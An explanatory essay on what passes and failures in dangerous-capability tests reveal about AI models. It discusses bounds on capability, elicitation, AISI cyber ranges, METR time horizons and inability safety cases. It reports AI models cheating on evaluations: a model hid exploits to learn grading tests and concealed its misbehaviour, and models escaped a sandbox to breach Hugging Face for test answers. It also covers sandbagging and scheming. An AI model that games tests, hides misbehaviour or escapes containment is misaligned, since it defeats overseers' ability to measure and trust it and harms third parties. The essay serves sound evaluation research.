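# What success and failure on dangerous capability tests show about an AI model

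## What does it mean for a test result to set a limit on what a model can do?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of the models tested are large language models, general-purpose systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write programs and, with the right software around them, carry out long tasks on a computer. Their skills come from training rather than being programmed in one by one, so developers often learn which skills a model has only by trying it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early case for testing for dangerous skills. The skills they list include cyber-offence, manipulation, help with acquiring weapons, and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to break out of its environment and keep copies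 of AI systems running elsewhere.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that relies on dangerous capability tests. A developer may set a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of ability at which it will add safeguards or hold a model back. If a model stays below the threshold, the developer can release it without those safeguards. It therefore matters what a poor result establishes about a model, and whether it establishes as much as a good one.

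### The four steps of a test

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure for an existing model. Evaluators first identify the ways the system could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for the harmful tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as not releasing the model or not training it further until the risk is resolved.

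A word game illustrates the procedure without dangerous detail. Shevlane and colleagues mention "Make-me-say", a Google DeepMind project in which a language model has to lead a person who does not know about the game to say a word chosen beforehand. The threat is a model that manipulates people, for example into handing over money. The game is the proxy task, and the attempt is a series of conversations with different partners and words. For the action, suppose the developer has decided to hold back any model that can win half its games.

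The fourth step includes an instruction for a model that succeeds but none for a model that fails. Barnett and Thiergart point out that, in practice, an "implicit assumption" takes the place of the missing instruction, namely that if evaluators cannot get a model to do well on the proxy tasks, it is unlikely to have dangerous capabilities and will be safe to deploy.

### Score, ability, tendency and risk

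A win rate in Make-me-say is a score, a record of what the model did with certain prompts and partners. The model's ability, or capability, is what it could do under better conditions. Its tendency, often called "propensity" in the literature, is what it does when nobody is pushing it either way. The risk is the harm to be expected from its existence or release. People often confuse these four, partly because a single number in a developer's report can seem to stand for any of them.

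Shevlane and colleagues ask separately how capable a model is of causing extreme harm and how inclined it would be to do so. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. When evaluators test for capability, they assume the bad intention and measure only whether the model has the means to act on it.

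Scores for ability and tendency can also diverge in practice. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, measures hazardous knowledge, resistance to harmful requests and the harmfulness of the answers a model does give, and holds that no one of these scores determines the others. A model may know dangerous facts but refuse to share them, or it may refuse nearly every request but give usable help on the few it answers. Occasionally a single event is evidence of both what models can do and what they tend to do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

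Risk depends on many things outside the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures each attacker on a ladder below a gate, which marks the point where a particular harm becomes feasible. Money, expertise, materials and access are rungs that the attacker may already have, and a model adds some of the missing ones. The same model can lift a well-equipped laboratory over the gate but leave a novice far below it. Someone with no audience, for example, may be unable to spread propaganda however much of it the model writes.

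### Capability as a maximum

Separating a model's score from its ability requires a definition of ability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Under bad conditions, such as when the room is poorly lit or he is distracted, Kevin makes mistakes, but he still has the skill. For a language model, the conditions include the wording of the prompt, the rule for picking each next word from the model's output, and any tools the model can use. Evaluators call these conditions, along with time and computing budget, the test setup. To compare two models fairly, Harding and Sharadin advise finding the conditions in which each does best.

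That advice translates easily into a formula. Let $S$ be the set of all test setups that some stated rules and budget allow, and let $p(s)$ be the share of attempts at which the model would succeed, in the long run, under setup $s$. The model's capability at the task, relative to $S$, is the highest of these rates:

$$C_S = \max_{s \in S} p(s)$$

An evaluator who tests one setup, $s_0$, gets an estimate of $p(s_0)$. A maximum is at least as large as any of the values it ranges over, so

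$$p(s_0) \le C_S .$$

Taken alone, a test result sets a lower limit on what a model can do, but no upper limit.

In an invented example, one team explains Make-me-say to a model in a single line, and the model wins 4 of 40 games. A second team lets the same model plan in private before each message and gives it a few transcripts of games that other players won, and it wins 30 of 40. Bad luck alone doesn't explain the first team's result, because a standard 95% interval around 4 out of 40 runs from about 3% to 24%, far short of the developer's threshold of one half. Playing 4,000 games would reduce the statistical error in the win rate for the one-line prompt, but it wouldn't narrow the gap between that rate and the model's win rate under the best setup.

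The second team's result also has statistical uncertainty. A score can come out above the true rate by luck, so the cautious floor is about 59%, the lower end of the interval around 30 out of 40, rather than the observed 75%. A third team with a better idea could raise that floor, but a later team's failure would lower it only if it exposed a mistake in the second team's result.

The formula has no definite meaning until someone specifies what $S$ contains. A customer who uses a model through a website can change little besides the prompt. A person who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can also change the surrounding software and train the model further. The second set of setups contains the first, so the capability relative to it is at least as high. Harding and Sharadin account for this difference with what they call deployment-specific abilities. A perfect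 content filter, for example, would remove a harmful ability from the whole product but leave it intact in the underlying model. Further training is harder for them to account for because, strictly, they count a retrained model as a new one. They grant, though, that if a little training brings out a skill, this is indirect evidence that the skill was already there. Someone testing for danger has good reason to include further training in $S$, because anyone who stole the weights could also train the model.

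*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also defines capability in terms of a budget, as the targets a system can reach within given budgets of work and given bounds on its input. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what models can do, argues that a statement about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" unless it comes with an account of the elicitation (the work that went into getting the model's best performance).

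*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability differently, as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. Under this definition, one failed item is "an observation rather than a diagnosis", while consistent failure across the group establishes a weakness. This is more useful for a developer deciding what to repair for ordinary customers, but it works poorly for judging danger, because an attacker needs only one setup that works, however the model typically performs. The first team's forty games would count as establishing a weakness, since the pattern of failure in them was stable.

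### One setup against every setup

On the definition as a maximum, "can" and "cannot" are claims of different logical shapes. To say that the model can win half its games is to say that at least one setup in $S$ reaches that rate:

$$\exists s \in S : p(s) \ge 0.5$$

To say that it cannot is to say that every setup in $S$ falls short:

$$\forall s \in S : p(s) < 0.5$$

Success in one test setup shows that a model can do a task, but failure in a thousand setups doesn't show that it can't, unless evaluators have reason to think it would also fail in the setups they didn't try. That reason has to come from further premises about the test and the effort put into it.

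Harding and Sharadin find the same asymmetry in what philosophers call the orthodox account of ability. On this account, a model can do something if it does so reliably under at least one set of background conditions, and is unable to do it only if no such set exists. Showing ability therefore takes only one such setup, but it takes more than one lucky run. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. With enough luck, UNIFORM will produce any text, including a correct proof or a working program, but nobody would want to say that it is able to write either.

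They think that even reliable success can mislead. For example, a prompt might tell a model to answer 57 to every question and then ask for the sum of 23 and 34. The model would be right every time without doing any addition. They propose that, roughly, a model can do a thing if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", where trying means only that an attempt at the task is the best explanation of the output. They suggest checking this by varying the prompt. The output should change when a detail that matters to the task changes (24 for 23), but not when an irrelevant one does ("plus" for the sign). In Make-me-say, an evaluator could swap the target word. If partners say "umbrella" just as often when the target is "lantern", the model was not steering them to say it, and they may have said it because of the weather.

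On Harding and Sharadin's conditional account, a model that refuses a task has not tried it, so the refusal is not evidence about its ability. This matters more for danger tests than for sums, because many models refuse harmful requests after developers have trained them on human ratings of their answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly changes how often a model tries, rather than how well it does when it tries.

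The paper's evaluation procedure is less strict than its definition. The evaluator tests the model under "several" sets of background conditions and concludes that the model is unable to do the task if there is "no such set" in which it reliably succeeds. If that means none of the sets tested, the procedure repeats the mistake of inferring failure under all conditions from failure under some. If it means no set at all, the procedure is correct, but no evaluator could complete it by testing the sets one at a time.

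### "At least this capable" and "at most this risky"

Shevlane and colleagues made most of this argument in 2023 without speaking of bounds. They warned of a "capability overhang", meaning abilities a model has that the research community doesn't know about. Their example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had been around for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps, could significantly improve its performance. They asked for tests that reveal such latent abilities, and they listed "overtrust in evaluations" among the limitations of their approach. *Declare and Justify* turned warnings like these into a list of assumptions that developers should state and defend. A month later, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued more bluntly in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*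 that a success establishes a lower bound on capability but that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have got the best out of a model. They make a partial exception for misuse, where evaluators need to consider only what human attackers could get out of the model. In the notation above, $S$ shrinks to the attackers' setups, but evaluators still have to search them. By October 2026, Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, called it "a commonplace" that tests bound capability only from below.

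"Upper bound" can also mean the best performance an agent can achieve with ample resources. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase this way when it recommends trials like one in which an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded for about $1,000, with one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where some credentials were stored. Such trials try to get near $C_S$ from below. A success gives a higher floor, but it is no evidence that the agent could not have done something harder.

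The two claims that people confuse differ in direction and in what they are about. "At least this capable" sets a floor on task performance, such as that this model can win at least 59% of its games when it has room to plan. "At most this risky" sets a ceiling on harm, such as that releasing this model will lead to no more than a stated amount of fraud. Four wins in forty don't directly support the second claim. To reach it, a developer must first infer from the low score a ceiling on the model's ability at the game, including in setups nobody tried, and then infer from that a ceiling on fraud, which may not require skill at word games. Barnett and Thiergart found an assumption in current practice that combines both inferences, first that a model is "unlikely to have dangerous capabilities" and then that it is "safe to deploy."

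## What does a success prove?

"At least this capable" is the easier of the two claims to support, because one real success proves it for that task and test setup. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed, at what cost, or on which other tasks. A simulated network attack built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, illustrates these limits.

### Three finishes in ten

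AISI calls the simulation "The Last Ones". The model plays an intruder who already has a foothold in a company's network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, including scouting the network, stealing login details and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

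In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three finishes are plenty to settle that the model can do it. A program with no skill does not stumble through 32 linked steps, and even if the model's true success rate were 1%, three or more finishes in ten attempts would happen only about once in 9,000 such trials. The rate itself is much less certain. An exact 95% interval takes as its lower end the rate $p_L$ at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and as its upper end the rate $p_U$ at which three or fewer would:

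$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{10-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{10-k}=0.025$$

The ten attempts are compatible with a model that finishes the task anywhere from about 7% to about 65% of the time.

Whether an attacker would care about reliability depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. Ten tries give about an even chance at the bottom of the interval, and two tries give an 88% chance at the top. An attacker therefore needs high reliability if the first mistake would expose them, but hardly any if they can try again undetected.

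AISI points out that the network in The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks defensive software that real companies often have, and that the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. It therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has provided access to the network. AISI says it cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

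AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the earlier version's rate. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if both versions had the same true success rate, a gap at least this wide would still appear about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

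### Price and reach

By the end of 2026 AISI had a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. A model had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one more run lost to an infrastructure problem. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about the true success rate, since the exact 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 12 starts at about 74%.

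The two models' scores are indistinguishable, but GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper and faster. Its median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, against $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the fastest run at about $50. These prices would deter few attackers, but they would need a version of the model without its safeguards against hacking, which AISI had switched off.

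A model's success can also be genuine but cost more than the same result from a person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has proposed comparing how much a person and a model must each spend to achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had put in roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run, and the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. Both could improve on a heavily optimised record, but METR estimated that human work was better value for larger budgets.

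Barnett and Thiergart allow a modest statistical inference about other tasks. If a model correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, one can expect about the same on further questions from that set. Real tasks don't come from the set, so the 60% may not hold for them.

A model that succeeds on one task may fail on others of similar length, even within the same collection. METR sorts tasks by how long they take a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who tested only a task from the first group would have seen no failures. Whether success carries over to work outside the collection is more disputed. Witkin, in *Against the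 METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial to be good evidence about real work, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models do far worse on actual research tasks.

### Passing without doing the task

All this assumes that the model did the task in each recorded success. A test can record a pass when the model did something easier, or nothing relevant.

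A model may pass a test because it saw the answer in training. Hacking puzzles often come from public competitions, whose players post their solutions afterwards, and a model trained on those posts can repeat a solution without working anything out. That would help an attacker who meets the same weakness, but it isn't evidence that the model could exploit a different one. Private tasks reduce this risk as long as they stay private, and METR runs its own only through services that promise to keep no data. Evaluators can also change a detail of the task, much as they can swap the target word in Make-me-say, because a memorised solution will then usually fail.

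Leaks can also happen during the test, when the solution is in a file or on a website that the model can reach. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which prevents leaks from websites. A leak during the test is easier to prove than memorisation, because evaluators can search the log for the moment when the model opened the file.

A faulty grader passes work that it should fail. For example, a program that checks only whether a report exists would pass an empty file. The faults are often subtler. METR found that models' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. (Graders can also reject correct work, which makes a model look weaker than it is.) Chance can make a model appear to improve, too. In the speed contest, two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, at first seemed to have made progress, but careful checking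 showed that their gains were random noise.

Hints from the evaluator are harder to classify, because nearly every test contains some help. If the prompt names the machine with the weakness, a success shows only that the model can exploit the weakness, since the evaluator located it. The agent that published an iPhone app needed a person to step in once over its login details, so strictly its success shows what it can do with that help. A planted route is also a hint, though a weaker one, because it guarantees that there is something to find. Zero Energy had no such guarantee, and AISI gave the models only an objective, so successes there are better evidence than finishing The Last Ones.

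However, the runs are evidence for a smaller task than AISI had in mind. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no login details. The runs therefore show that the models can take over the research systems from this inside position, but not that they can get there from outside. AISI plans to fix the router and test the two starting points separately.

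Some of the other conditions favoured the models, by design or necessity. The machines had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off a set of Windows security features that didn't work well in the simulation. The successes are still real, but a description of them should include these conditions.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol result

Cheating is the most troublesome source of false passes, because a model that cheats can do it on many tasks. In June 2026, METR could not produce a usable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating.

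METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon. It gives a model over a hundred software tasks, six runs each, and for most of them it has timed skilled people on the same task. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. In simplified form, the curve is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is called the 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that METR would expect the model to succeed about half the time at tasks like these that take an expert two hours. It has nothing to do with how long the model works.

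METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In its intermediate submissions for some tasks, the model hid exploits that revealed details of the tests METR would use to grade it. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

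METR then had to decide what to do with those runs, and the choice moved the estimate by a factor of more than twenty:

| How METR scores a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR regards none of these numbers as a robust measurement. The reasons differ from row to row.

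Scoring a cheating run as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. If it could have solved some of those tasks, the estimate of 11.3 hours is too low, which is acceptable for a lower bound. But the estimate is a reliable lower bound only if the reviewers caught the cheating. METR searches the runs with language models and keywords, and several people check what the search finds. METR also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and any cheating the reviewers miss counts as an honest success and raises the estimate.

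Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated can bias the result unless the model cheated at random. METR says it lost all data for several informative long tasks. With so little data on long tasks, the curve can stay high almost indefinitely, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. If the model tended to cheat where it would otherwise have failed, leaving out those runs also makes it look more capable than it is.

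The 270-hour figure is the hardest to interpret. A task's human time is how long a person needs to solve it as intended. Someone who copied the answer from the hidden source code might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes, so a model that does the same has not shown that it can do work that takes a person eight hours. The figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

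METR based its conclusion about danger on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend, rather than on the horizon. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

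### Whether cheating is a capability

A model that cheats fails the task it was given, but its success at cheating still demonstrates a real ability. For example, to reveal a hidden set of tests through a submission, the model has to work out how the grader handles submissions and find a flaw in that process. This takes hacking skill, whatever the original task was about, so the cheating runs may be more informative than the honest ones for someone worried about cyberattacks.

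The break-in at Hugging Face was a far more serious demonstration. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and gave themselves greater privileges to reach the test solutions. Those solutions were worthless as test answers, but the episode was better proof that the models could break into a real company than anything the test could have produced, because the target was real and nobody had planted the weakness. CSIS also reports that, weeks earlier, models in training had been cheating together on tasks that were accidentally impossible. No pass on an impossible task is genuine, so evaluators can include a few on purpose as a simple check for cheating.

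Not every cheat is such strong evidence of capability. Reading an answer left in the working folder takes no special skill, and it mostly shows that the model was willing to look. This willingness is a tendency, and METR believes that the wording of the prompt and the task can change how often a model cheats. It makes sense to record what the model had to do to cheat and to judge that as a separate task with its own difficulty.

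In hacking tests, the line between cheating and success is blurred. When the GPT-6 models used the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, they exploited a bug in the test environment, which looks like cheating under METR's definition for software tasks. AISI counted the runs as successes from a different starting position. AISI's treatment and METR's definition are consistent if the aim of a test determines what counts as cheating. AISI wanted to find out about things like exploiting a badly configured router, whereas METR wanted to know whether a model can write software.

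### Tests with a ceiling

A model can also be too capable for a test to measure. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it doesn't. If a model solves every task, the best-fitting horizon is infinite, because a larger $h$ in the formula above makes success more likely on every task and so always fits the data better. With two or three failures among the long tasks, the estimate becomes finite, but it depends on those few failures.

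Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this limit in February 2026, when METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. In March, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview and reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

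The estimate is "at least" 16 hours because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Sixteen hours is not a statistical lower bound, since the interval begins at 8.5 hours and a true horizon of ten hours would be compatible with the data. The intervals for the two Claude models also overlap almost entirely, so the horizons alone cannot show how much better Mythos Preview is. The two models differ more clearly on The Last Ones, where evaluators can count the steps completed.

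AISI ran into the same problem with its shorter cyber tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget for The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted it. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. It keeps the limit to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. In the notation of the previous section, AISI has deliberately chosen a poor setup $s_0$, which is reasonable for drawing a trend but makes the resulting floor lower than it need be.

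Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but models soon solve those too. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and, Engadget reports, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models have now solved it in every completed run, so it too gives only a lower bound on their capabilities, which AISI says probably exceed what the test has shown.

METR published its own extended task collection on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The collection includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. METR also added work that a program cannot easily grade, and the models score far below the maximum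 on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

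## What must be true before a failure shows that a model is unable?

It is tempting to conclude from METR's result that the models can't design a useful evaluation. Anyone who draws that kind of conclusion about a dangerous ability relies on an argument with two premises:

1. If the model could do the harmful thing, it would pass the proxy task in this test.
2. It did not pass.

The conclusion is that it cannot do the harmful thing. The argument is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Evaluators can check from their records whether the model passed. The "if" sentence is much harder to support, because it combines several claims about the world, the test and the model. In the Make-me-say example it would read: if this model could talk people out of their money, it would win at least half its games in this test. That holds only if six things are true:

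- The evaluators have considered every relevant way of doing the harm (coverage). A model might defraud people with forged invoices, which involve no conversation.
- Any model that can do the harm in one of those ways can also do the proxy task (necessity). A model that frightens people into paying may be hopeless at steering them towards a word.
- The test setup brings out as much ability as the model's users or attackers could (elicitation). A one-line prompt probably doesn't.
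- The model tried to do the task (effort).
- The evaluators made enough runs to see a success from a model that succeeds only occasionally (runs).
- Nothing that anyone adds to the model during deployment, and nothing that it learns there, changes the result (stability).

Suppose a model can commit the fraud. Coverage means that the evaluators considered at least one way it can do so, and necessity means that it could therefore win the game under some conditions. Elicitation means that the test includes those conditions, effort means that the model tries to win, and enough runs make it likely that the test records a win. If any of these five is missing, the model can fail the test and still be able to commit the fraud. Stability matters because the other five show at most that the model is unable today, while the developer's decision covers the months or years in which people will use it.

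If one of the conditions for inferring inability isn't met, either an able model or an unable one could have produced the failure, so evaluators can't conclude from it that the model is able or that it is unable.

### Published versions of the argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out what they call the standard structure of an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. An inability argument relies on the model being too weak to cause the harm, even without safeguards. The paper compares the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is an infant, while an argument from safeguards is like saying that he is in jail.

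An inability argument claims that a model could not carry out a dangerous task in any setting, so it has to hold even for a model whose weights anyone can download and change. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, lists the strategies that users or the model itself could pursue if nothing restricted them. It then designs proxy tasks so that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The developer must show that the model fails the tasks even after being trained to do them, that such training reliably brings out abilities the model has, and that the model will stay unable throughout its deployment. The red team must also be about as good as users and the model at thinking of strategies. Clymer and colleagues expect this to be difficult to justify, partly because testers are unlikely to find the best scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use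 tools and work in steps.

The testers' main tool for elicitation is supervised fine-tuning. They do the proxy tasks themselves, record how they did them, and train the model further on these demonstrations. If the model still fails, that is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after prompting alone, because fine-tuning directly trains the model to do the task. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, is weaker evidence, because a model that never succeeds by chance gets no reward to learn from.

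Clymer and colleagues give four ways that fine-tuning can also miss an ability. The training can go wrong technically, the demonstrations can be too few or too similar, and a sufficiently advanced model might deliberately resist the training. The model might also have a different way of doing the task from the one demonstrated. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this last case with a model that can solve hard physics problems either by deriving the answer or by programming a simulation. If the model is better at simulating but the demonstrations contain only derivations, the training will steer it away from its better method and its score may understate what it can do.

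Balesni and colleagues are concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, so they pay more attention than the others to whether the model tried. They offer three ways to argue that a model is not sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The developer can show that the model is incapable of sandbagging, monitor its reasoning for signs of it, or take steps to prevent it. Each approach has a limitation. A developer who is testing for the skills that sandbagging requires can't assume that the model lacks them. Monitoring works only while the model reasons where people can read it. The main form of prevention is training on good demonstrations, but when a task takes many steps, the model's own earlier steps may lead to situations unlike those in the demonstrations, and it might then underperform.

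A model can also fail to try for more ordinary reasons. It may refuse, and a refusal is no evidence about its ability, as Harding and Sharadin argued. It may also cheat on a task it could have done honestly, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have done in some of METR's runs.

The amount of elicitation needed depends on whose abilities the evaluators have to match. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify the premise by giving evaluators a version of the model without safety training and the right to fine-tune it, while customers get only monitored access. If a model acts on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, so evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its ability.

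Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked the argument out in the most detail, for cyberattacks. All four papers contain most of the six parts, though they divide them differently:

| Part | Clymer and colleagues | Goemans and colleagues | Balesni and colleagues | Barnett and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Testers match users and the model at finding strategies | Developers have chosen the right attack scenarios | The list of capabilities is complete and the tasks cover it | Evaluators have considered all relevant threats |
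| Necessity | A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot carry out the strategies | The proxy tasks and pass marks are adequate | Results on the tasks predict behaviour in deployment | Success at the proxy is a requirement for the harm |
| Elicitation | Fine-tuning reliably brings out ability | Evaluators were rigorous enough for the attacker in question | The score is near the model's ceiling, or evaluators can extrapolate to it | Evaluators got out the model's full ability |
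| Effort | Within elicitation | A separate claim: no sandbagging | Within elicitation | Within elicitation |
| Runs | No separate premise | No separate premise | No separate premise | No separate premise |
| Stability | The model stays unable as it learns or people modify it | Developers monitor for new attacks and revise the safety case | Partly, in forecasts of better elicitation | Partly, in enhancements after training |

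Balesni and colleagues divide coverage into identifying dangerous capabilities and having tasks that test for them, because evaluators can do the first without the second. They describe threat modelling as drawing a graph of capabilities, with arrows showing which ones depend on others. Every capability in the graph needs a task, unless failure on the existing tasks is a good predictor of failure on the missing ones.

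A model's inability may not be stable. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that can't develop a biological weapon when it is tested but fills in the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. A developer can keep testing the model and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, but this only works if nobody has copied the weights. The alternative is to establish a margin of safety by also testing the model on easier versions of the task. If it fails those too, it would have to improve more before it became dangerous. A model that just misses the pass mark has almost no margin, while GPT-2, a much earlier language model from OpenAI, has such a large one that no new scaffolding is likely to make it catastrophic.

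### From power stations to puzzles

Goemans and colleagues lay out their template as a tree. A broad claim about safety is at the top, and each level replaces a claim with narrower ones until evidence can support them directly. For many of the steps, they add a side claim about what must be true for the step to work. Most of the six parts appear in these side claims. They also attach "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

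The top of the branch is the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this risk into familiar kinds of attack, which a developer can test for in advance, and new kinds, which it has to watch for after release. For the familiar kinds, the developer writes scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the scenario they work through in full, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with little or no knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The claim is that the model cannot make this person as good as a "cybersecurity apprentice" (someone with one to three years of professional experience) at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as energy or water supply.

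For a failure to show that a model is unable, the tests must cover enough scenarios. The developer doesn't have to test them all. It can start with those that demand the least skill, on the reasoning that a model that is no help there is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. But governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list of scenarios may be incomplete. The suggested remedy is to work with national cybersecurity authorities. The list is also ordered by the skill a person would need, which may not match what is easy for a model. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved some tasks and always failed others that take people about as long, which suggests that difficulty for people is only a rough guide to difficulty for a model.

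Nobody can test the claim on a real power station, so the next step substitutes two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one about discovering weaknesses and the other about exploiting them. In each puzzle, the player must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The pass marks come from the scores of people at each level of skill. Experiments with such people and expert judgement support the side claim that the puzzles and pass marks are adequate. One defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose puzzles that the model does badly on. Another is that skills can interact, so adding up scores on separate puzzles may not capture everything the model could do in a real attack.

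The lowest level of the argument is the result itself, for example that the model did not score above the apprentice's mark in discovering weaknesses. Its side claim is that there was no under-elicitation, which Goemans and colleagues split into two claims.

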